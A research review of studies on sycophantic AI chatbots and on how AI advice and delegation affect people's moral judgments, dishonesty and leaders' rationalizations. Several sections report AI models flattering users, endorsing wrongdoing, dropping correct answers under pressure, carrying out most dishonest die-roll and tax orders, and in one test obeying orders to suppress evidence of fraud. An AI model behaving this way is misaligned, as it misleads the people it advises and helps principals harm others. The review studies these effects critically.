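Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and according to the abstract, AI did so "49% more often." This gap appears to be in percentage points, because a chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39 percent. That would put the models' average near 88 percent, rather than 58 percent (39 × 1.49). These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, and fewer than a third of a typical model's answers did. According to the 2025 preprint, the human answers came from advice columnists and writers of top-voted Reddit replies, who may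 be blunter than the friends people usually ask.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

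Naveed and Fain used a test that depends less on forum votes, which are a debatable standard. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, the model cleared both parties in 25 percent of the pairs. When told to put agreement first, it cleared both in 63 percent.

Newer models are still sycophantic, though scores depend heavily on the test. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, eight models current in September 2026 gave sycophantic replies in 26 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios that invited them. GPT-6 Astra did so in 27 percent, and an instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3 percent. But when the user deserved support, the same instruction raised its failure rate from 1 percent to 15.5 percent. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026),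 the rate at which 17 models reversed their stance ranged from 5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 56 percent for the small model Mistral-7B, and more capable models tended to reverse less.

### After a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their conduct. The endorsing version took users' side about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

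People who discussed their own quarrel with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than people who received disapproval. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The imagined disputes produced larger differences, of 1.5 to 2 points in feeling right and 1 to 1.5 points in willingness to make amends. In their messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

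These judgments did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or on whether participants thought a human had written it. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why they affected the judgments.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval. They left out a neutral adviser because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that the two kinds of advice lead to different judgments, but not whether endorsement makes people surer than they would otherwise have been, since disapproval may have made them less sure.

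Two of the same researchers later worked with a different team on a study that did include a neutral chatbot, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the agreeable chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and rated themselves no higher relative to the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral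 chatbot did.

Much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproval lowering people's confidence. But the agreeable chatbot still did some harm. People were more willing to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the other versions' advice, and they became slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

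### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in the first experiment talked about gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to validate one group's views and challenge another's, and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about dogs and cats.

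*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people whose views the chatbot validated became 2.7 percentage points more extreme, and their certainty rose by 4 points. People whose views it challenged became 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

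Their third experiment tested the effects of praise and facts separately. When chatbots gave facts, people who heard only facts for their own side ended up more extreme than people who heard facts against it. There was no such difference when chatbots agreed or disagreed without giving facts. Praise did make the conversation more enjoyable. The results fit Kunda's view that people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe, since the chatbot's facts supplied one.

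Naveed and Fain looked for similar effects with a newer model and less heated topics, such as a four-day working week. In discussions with 200 people, opinions changed about 37 percent of the time and average confidence rose, whether the chatbot was agreeable, ordinary or told to put accuracy first. The clearest difference was that confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 4 percent of those with the ordinary one. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed modest effects on opinions.

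### Evidence drawn from one's own guess

People may become overconfident with an agreeable chatbot even if they have no wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for an ideal Bayesian. Suppose she tells a chatbot her best guess, and it gives her the kind of evidence she would expect to see if the guess were true. She thinks the evidence comes from the world. On average,

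*her belief after the evidence = her belief before it*

An agreeable chatbot draws its evidence from the user's own beliefs. Across many such users, this evidence has exactly the mix they already expected, so it cannot move their average belief toward the truth. But each user hears mostly support for her own guess and becomes surer of it.

In an invented example, 100 ministers each think it 60 percent likely that a flood has made a fair vote impossible. Four in five mayors will report serious damage if it has, and one in five if it has not. Sixty of the ministers tell a chatbot that a fair vote is impossible, and 40 tell it that one is possible. The chatbot gives each minister five mayors' reports, four of which fit what she told it. The 60 end up about 99 percent sure that a fair vote is impossible, and the 40 about 98 percent sure that it is possible. The average belief among all 100 that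 a fair vote is impossible is still about 60 percent, and the changes in their confidence did not depend on the state of the polling stations.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a puzzle adapted from Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind them. The rule was three even numbers, but participants could easily guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of two further rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, and they guessed again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

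| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that obeyed the rule but contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as usual | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and both groups became more confident. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions on how to choose sequences. That group found the rule 11.8 percent of the time, so flattery was probably not why the others did badly.

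No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show that the ordinary one made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. People who got random sequences were also more likely to drop out before rating their confidence (16 percent, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). About 70 percent of people who got random sequences still failed to find the rule, though they knew something was wrong with their guess.

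### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, has documented almost 300 cases. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations to test whether sycophancy alone could cause this.

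The simulated user is undecided about whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, more often the one she thinks is more likely to be true. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whichever fact, real or invented, best supports the opinion she has just voiced. She updates her beliefs perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

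Suppose the chatbot may report only true facts. When she voices her false opinion that vaccines are dangerous, it can find support for it whenever at least one of the two facts points the wrong way. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent, by the same formula that gives the chance of finding a weak justification in a long search. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40 percent of the time, or 60 percent if vaccines really were dangerous. The selected truths therefore look much like the reports she would expect if her opinion were correct.

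Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts. It happened less often when the chatbot could only state true facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even if only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

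Warning users also helped but did not solve the problem. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how much, were misled less often. But a chatbot that could only state true facts misled these users more than one that could invent them, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

The simulation shows that such spirals do not require wishful thinking, but it cannot show how common they are. The simulated user never reads a newspaper or talks to a doctor, while real people usually have other sources that would contradict the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues point out that human yes-men could cause the same problem.

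### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

The broadest experiment on people's decisions found the opposite of what most of these results suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had right answers, such as working out a tax bill. Others were about risk or fairness, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much of a contest winner's prize to pass to the loser. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision in one of three ways: alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

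The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leaning. Without a chatbot, the choices of people leaning in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation. The conversations narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was about the same for moral decisions as for others.

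The extra instruction raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 percent, and this version left people's choices about where they would have been without a chatbot. Sycophancy did push people toward their first leaning, but in the ordinary chatbot something else outweighed it, which Conlon and Schwardmann think was information. Someone who leans toward giving a lot of money away has probably thought less about the reasons against, so she can learn something new even when only a minority of the considerations oppose her leaning. In tasks with right answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

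Before publishing, they asked 249 researchers to predict the result. About 82 percent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further toward their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot also made people more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with right answers and 0.12 in tasks without them. But it did not make them more certain that their first leaning had been correct, so they were more confident in a choice they had partly revised. The more sycophantic version increased certainty more but seems to have reduced errors less.

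### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared an agreeable chatbot with.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result for the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving chatbot | Feeling in the right after a real quarrel | 1.04 points higher out of 7 |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | Extremity of a political opinion | 2.7 percentage points higher |
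| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | Certainty about personal matters | No significant difference |
| Batista and Griffiths | Chatbot giving random examples | Finding a hidden rule | 5.9% success instead of 29.5% (ordinary chatbot) |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Choices in 30 tasks | Moved away from the first leaning (ordinary chatbot) or no change (more sycophantic version) |

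Rathje and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. Comparing the validating chatbot only with the challenging one would have given a difference in extremity of about 5 points, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. Comparing only Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots would have shown that more sycophancy moves people toward their first leaning. Both results would be correct, but people deciding whether to consult a chatbot need to know how it compares with not using one.

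The studies also measure different outcomes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices became more moderate while confidence rose, so measuring only certainty might suggest harm where measuring choices would show improvement. Higher confidence is a problem only if it rises more than accuracy does. That happened in the puzzle experiment, where people were surer of wrong answers, but not clearly in the tasks where the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors.

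The task probably matters most. A chatbot can teach people something new about taxes or lotteries. In a quarrel, the user may most need to hear the other person's side, which endorsing replies tend to leave out. People also have more of their self-image at stake when they ask whether they behaved badly than when they decide how much to invest. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks involved fairness and generosity, but participants had not yet done anything they needed to excuse. The experiment is the best evidence on ordinary decisions, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved. A minister who asks whether she was right to postpone an election is more like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments than like someone choosing a lottery.

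The findings are more consistent on how sycophancy works. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than flattery did, and Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts changed opinions while praise did not. In both the puzzle experiment and the simulation, the problem was which evidence the chatbot selected. Praising a plan may therefore do little harm if the chatbot also gives the best objection to it, but leaving that objection out may mislead people even if the chatbot's tone is neutral.

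### Do people want chatbots to agree with them?

People seem to like agreement, up to a point. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies as better than disapproving ones and were 13 percent more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. They often described it as objective or fair. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. The reasons that most set them apart from people who chose the other chatbots were that it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice.

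Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's liked their most agreeable chatbots no better than the ordinary version. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy users prefer. They sent the same questions to 54 other models from eight companies and found that all of them favored the user's leaning, with no clear trend since 2024.

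Competition for users may give companies little reason to make chatbots either more or less sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot kept its correct answers under pressure 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary chatbot and 9 percent for the most sycophantic version. Users of the accuracy-first chatbot rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while users of the most sycophantic version rated it 4.47.

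## What AI advice does to moral choices and cheating

An agreeable chatbot can make people surer of their views, but AI may also affect what they do. Suppose a minister who wants to postpone an election consults an AI system. It might persuade her that election dates matter less than she thought, and so change her judgment about whether the delay is right. It might not change her judgment but give her an excuse, so that she goes ahead with less guilt. Or she might tell it to "protect the government's position" and let it draft the order, so that she never has to say she wants a delay. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, mostly in small experiments with little at stake.

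### Chatbots that change people's verdicts

In 2023 Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's advice changed people's answers to a trolley dilemma, and that people underestimated its influence. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such changes last.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot that ran on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. In half the conversations, the chatbot argued for a milder judgment if the rating was above 5 and for a harsher one if it was below 5, without revealing this aim. In the other half, it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

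When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had given any rating low enough to test this. Ratings barely changed after neutral conversations. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

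The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a chatbot that pushed some ratings away from the middle would provide a stronger test. The neutral conversations also never touched on the act in question, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the act for five minutes rather than from the chatbot's arguments.

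Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them and judged each dilemma themselves. In ten dilemmas a harmful act leads to a greater good, and in the other ten a similar act does not. Comparing the answers gives each person two scores:

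*concern for consequences* = share of harms rejected when they do no greater good − share rejected when they do

*attachment to rules* = share of harms rejected when they do a greater good / (1 − *concern for consequences*)

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten useless harms and three of the ten useful ones scores 0.6 for consequences and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for rules.

In the first experiment, with 124 people, the two groups had similar scores beforehand. After the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules than the other group (*d* = 0.90) and lower on consequences (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, when people answered without a chatbot, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers rather than adopted a principle.

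In the second experiment, 274 Americans also gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The other chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who care about rules see a new policy as an act that might break one, and feel safer leaving the law alone. Their estimate assumes that nothing else explains why people with higher rule scores opposed the policies, and randomly assigning people to a chatbot cannot guarantee this.

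The reasons an AI gives may affect people's moral choices more than its verdict does. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard unconventional answers from an AI that gave only its verdict, an AI that added a sentence or two of justification, or a group of people on a video call. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, so the result does not depend on any particular model.

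People conformed more to the AI when it gave reasons than when it gave only verdicts (*d* = 0.80), and with reasons they conformed about as much as they did to the group. Those who heard only verdicts tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained. In the video group, 56 percent of the answers people gave aloud differed from their private written answers, compared with 2.6 percent among people who heard the AI's reasons. The group therefore seems to have produced outward agreement, while the AI's reasons may have changed people's minds. However, Venerina and colleagues describe their measure of conformity inconsistently, and the finding needs replication.

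### Getting a favorable verdict from a chatbot

None of these participants wanted a particular answer. People who have behaved badly usually do, and they can choose how to tell the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much the telling matters with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They altered details of each post and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 who was at fault. The developers have since replaced all four models.

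When the researchers added a claim of innocence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here," the models blamed the writer more often, by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man asked whether he had been wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, and most of the models blamed nobody. When a confident claim of innocence replaced his question, three of the four blamed him. However, the models became more lenient when the writer mentioned that the other person had a habit of behaving badly.

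The form of the question mattered much more. When the researchers sent only the story, without asking for a verdict, the share of replies that put the writer alone at fault fell from 38 to 9 percent. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these replies into categories, a task on which human raters agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time. The raters agreed 89 percent of the time on whether the writer was to blame, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do next, as most people probably would, may never hear that they were in the wrong.

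Users can also claim that others agree with them. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favored a certain answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers 40 percent of the time and abandoned right ones 32 percent of the time. On moral questions, both rates were about 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not tell good moral pressure from bad.

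That conclusion is too strong because, before any pressure, the models chose the "right" moral answer only half the time, no better than guessing between two options. If the answer key does not match what the models treat as right, they should move toward it and away from it equally often. The study does show that an unsupported appeal to experts can change a model's moral answer, though models differed greatly. GPT-4o changed its answer about 14 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 65 percent.

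### Advice as an excuse to lie

People may find it easier to do something they know is wrong once someone has recommended it. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* with 1,817 people, using the private die-roll task. Most participants first read a short text urging them either to report honestly or to lie. The text was written by a person or by GPT-J, a small model that is now long obsolete.

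| Text read before reporting | Average report (3.50 if everyone is honest) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI text urging honesty | 4.00 |
| Human text urging honesty | 3.92 |
| AI text urging lying | 4.59 |
| Human text urging lying | 4.58 |

Texts in favor of lying increased it, while texts in favor of honesty made no detectable difference. Participants in the table did not know who had written their text, but telling other participants that an AI had written theirs did not weaken its effect (4.61). This is a problem for policies that rely on labeling AI text.

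People who had read a text urging them to lie rated lying as more common and more justifiable than did people who had read one urging honesty (41 against 28 out of 100 for justifiability). This fits the idea that the advice served as an excuse. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been justifying lies they had already told.

A conversation may have less effect than a text written to push people one way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with an AI chatbot or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how they split the money. This is compatible with the GPT-J result, because GPT-J's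 texts had been screened for clear advice and the texts that encouraged lying offered an excuse to people who were already tempted, whereas a discussion about charity can also bring up reasons to give.

### Do other people accept the excuse?

Following advice might also protect people from blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first received advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Then 633 American evaluators learned about these people's choices and any advice they had received. The evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the selfish person.

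| Advice before the selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.34 |
| None | 5.41 |
| To be generous | 6.12 |

Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI, although evaluators held human advisers slightly more responsible. Using GPT-4 rather than another model is unlikely to matter, because evaluators never read the advice and knew only what it recommended.

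Evaluators judged people who ignored good advice more harshly than people who received none. A minister who cares about her reputation therefore takes a risk by consulting an adviser who might say no, at least if the public will find out, but not by consulting one who is sure to say yes. However, people in this experiment did not choose their advisers, and observers may be less forgiving of someone who went looking for permission. Each evaluator also judged every combination of advice and behavior, which may have made the advice seem more important than it would in a single real case.

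### Letting a machine do the cheating

A minister who tells an AI system to protect the government's position delegates both the act and the argument for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They call the person who gives the instructions the principal and the person or machine that carries them out the agent.

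In the first main study, 597 people had ten die rolls to report, each worth up to six cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed by writing a rule stating what to report for each number, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit."

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
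|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, with example data | about 50% |
| A machine, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures for those who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicitly people had to ask for cheating. To cheat with a rule, a person must write that a 2 should become a 6. With the dial, she only has to ask for profit, and the machine lies without being told to, which gives her a kind of moral wiggle room.

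The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so they have no direct evidence that the dial spared anyone guilt. Some people may not have seen an intermediate setting as an order to cheat. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who were dishonest with the dial cheated as much as possible. Vagueness also doesn't explain why people were less honest with explicit rules than when they reported for themselves, which the researchers had not predicted. None of this depends on a particular language model, because the experiments varied how people gave their instructions.

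### Whether the agent refuses

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. Human agents carried out only 42 percent of the fully dishonest orders, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions, while GPT-4 carried out 93 percent.

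The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35 percent of it to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed 26 percent of the orders to declare nothing, and GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent. This time principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83 percent of the income on average, compared with 85 percent for human agents.

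GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also obeyed most of the dishonest orders. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced obedience somewhat. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's message reduced it most, but a developer would have to write a separate ban for every way of cheating, and a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

Developers have since replaced all four models, so the 93 percent figure does not show how current ones behave. Later models vary widely. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive ordered AI agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. Over ten attempts each, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, the Chinese model GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and Grok-4 obeyed half the time. People who want an obedient agent may therefore only need to choose a model that complies. In a supplementary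 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals could choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

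## Would obedient AI advisers amplify rationalization in powerful people?

People who want an AI agent to carry out a dishonest order can often find one that will. A leader might also want an obedient adviser, one that writes the best case for whatever she has already decided. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." The argument behind this worry has four premises:

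1. Powerful people, like others, often favor a conclusion before they have reasons for it.
2. They act on it more readily when they have an acceptable justification.
3. Human advisers limit the supply of justifications, because they get tired, have consciences and reputations, and can leak or refuse.
4. An obedient AI removes those limits.

If all four are true, obedient AI would let leaders do things they would otherwise hold back from. An obedient AI does whatever its principal asks, which is different from sycophancy. If the minister who wants to postpone an election told an obedient AI to attack her plan, it would do so, whereas a sycophantic AI would tend to support the plan without being told to.

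Researchers have tested parts of this argument on students, online volunteers and a few groups of officials, but no published experiment seems to have given officeholders an AI adviser and measured whether it made them more willing to act on a conclusion they already favored.

### What a larger supply of arguments does

Someone who independently accepts each of *n* weak arguments with probability *q* will accept at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A minister is therefore much more likely to find a justification for a delay if an AI writes 20 weak arguments than if her staff bring her three.

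A skilled AI would also make each argument more convincing. If half of them got past her, five would almost certainly be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ = 0.97

If one in ten arguments passes, she would need 29 for a 95 percent chance that at least one does, but if half pass, she would need only five. So the quality of an AI's arguments could matter more than their number.

Asking human staff for more arguments also carries a risk. Suppose that each time she asks, there is a 5 percent chance that someone resigns or calls a journalist. By the same formula, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 requests is 64 percent. A minister who understood this would stop asking early, but she would have no such reason to stop with an AI that never refused or leaked.

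These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that she judges each argument independently. Suppose every argument for delay depends on the claim that displaced people cannot vote elsewhere, and there is a 40 percent chance that she knows this is false. Her chance of being convinced is then at most 60 percent, however many arguments the AI writes. It is therefore harder for an AI to supply excuses to a leader who knows the subject well.

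### How well the premises apply to rulers

There is some direct evidence that powerful people favor conclusions before they have reasons. Danish councilors misread figures that contradicted their politics about as badly as ordinary citizens did. American judges showed no clear bias of this kind when deciding legal problems, and the laboratory evidence that power itself makes people more hypocritical is thin. The argument requires only that leaders are like other people, which is a fair assumption outside their professional specialty. But the councilors and judges were answering hypothetical questions, and none of them risked losing office over their answers.

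The evidence that justifications make people more willing to act comes almost entirely from experiments in which ordinary participants had small sums at stake. Participants were more selfish when they could avoid learning how their choice affected someone else, and they lied more after reading a text that recommended lying. They acted in private, where little besides guilt discouraged them. A minister who delays an election acts in public with years of power at stake, so guilt may be a much smaller part of her decision.

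Even a powerful person may need a justification, because courts, colleagues and voters will ask for one. The Central Intelligence Agency sought a legal opinion before it waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, regardless of how its officers felt about it. A recent business dispute, in which a chatbot played a part, shows the same need for an official reason.

In 2021 the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought the American studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue exceeded $69.8 million. Each dollar of revenue above that threshold would cost Krafton $3.12. The contract left the studio's leaders in charge and allowed Krafton to fire them only for causes such as fraud or gross misconduct. Internal projections later showed that a new game would easily trigger the extra payment.

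In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that Krafton's chief executive consulted an AI chatbot "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy." Fortune (2026) identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT. Krafton fired three leaders of a game studio it had bought, claiming that the studio's game was not ready for release. After the studio's former owners sued, Krafton dropped this reason and claimed that two of the three had secretly half-retired and that all three had downloaded company data. The judge ruled that the new reasons were pretexts, because Krafton had long known about and accepted the two founders' smaller roles, and the three had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work. She ordered Krafton to give the studio's chief executive his job back.

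Krafton's reasons changed while its decision stayed the same, as one would expect of post hoc justification. But its chief executive already feared that he had signed a bad contract when he turned to the chatbot, so the case does not show that AI made him more willing to act. It also does not show that he believed the reasons, since people can offer a pretext without believing it.

In delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused far more dishonest orders than GPT-4 did, which is the best evidence that human advisers limit what a principal can do. These agents were strangers who risked only a small bonus by refusing. A minister's staff know her better and may care more about their reputations, but they could also lose their careers by refusing.

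Fear can remove the limits that human advisers provide, even without AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells a story from China's Qin dynasty in which the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some kept silent, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and the rest were terrified of him. Even so, some officials had told the truth, and he had to risk exposure to find out who they were, whereas an obedient AI would have called the deer a horse without any threat.

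AI removes most of the effort of rationalizing, but not every limit on it. Whether an AI acts on anything like a conscience depends on how its developer trained it, and some recent models have refused to help suppress evidence of crimes. Leaks also remain possible, since a chatbot can keep a fuller record than an aide's memory. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a law firm's commentary on the Krafton ruling, warns executives that their prompts may become evidence, and that the confidentiality of legal advice may not protect them if no lawyer was involved.

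Politicians face the same exposure. In October 2026 two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), they argued that both the questions and the answers are presidential records under federal law.

This protection works only if someone outside the government can demand the records. A ruler who controls the courts, or who runs a model on her own computers, could delete them. Niu also suspects that capable bureaucracies hide their AI failures without anyone planning it, because they fix problems internally before the public hears of them. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, those with stronger and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, though they may simply have had fewer failures.

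### How leaders already use chatbots

Leaders have begun to consult chatbots, and some have described how. Min (2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion." Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots*, quotes him listing "should we think the complete opposite?" among his questions. A leader who often asks that is using AI to test his conclusions, but we have only Kristersson's word for how he uses it.

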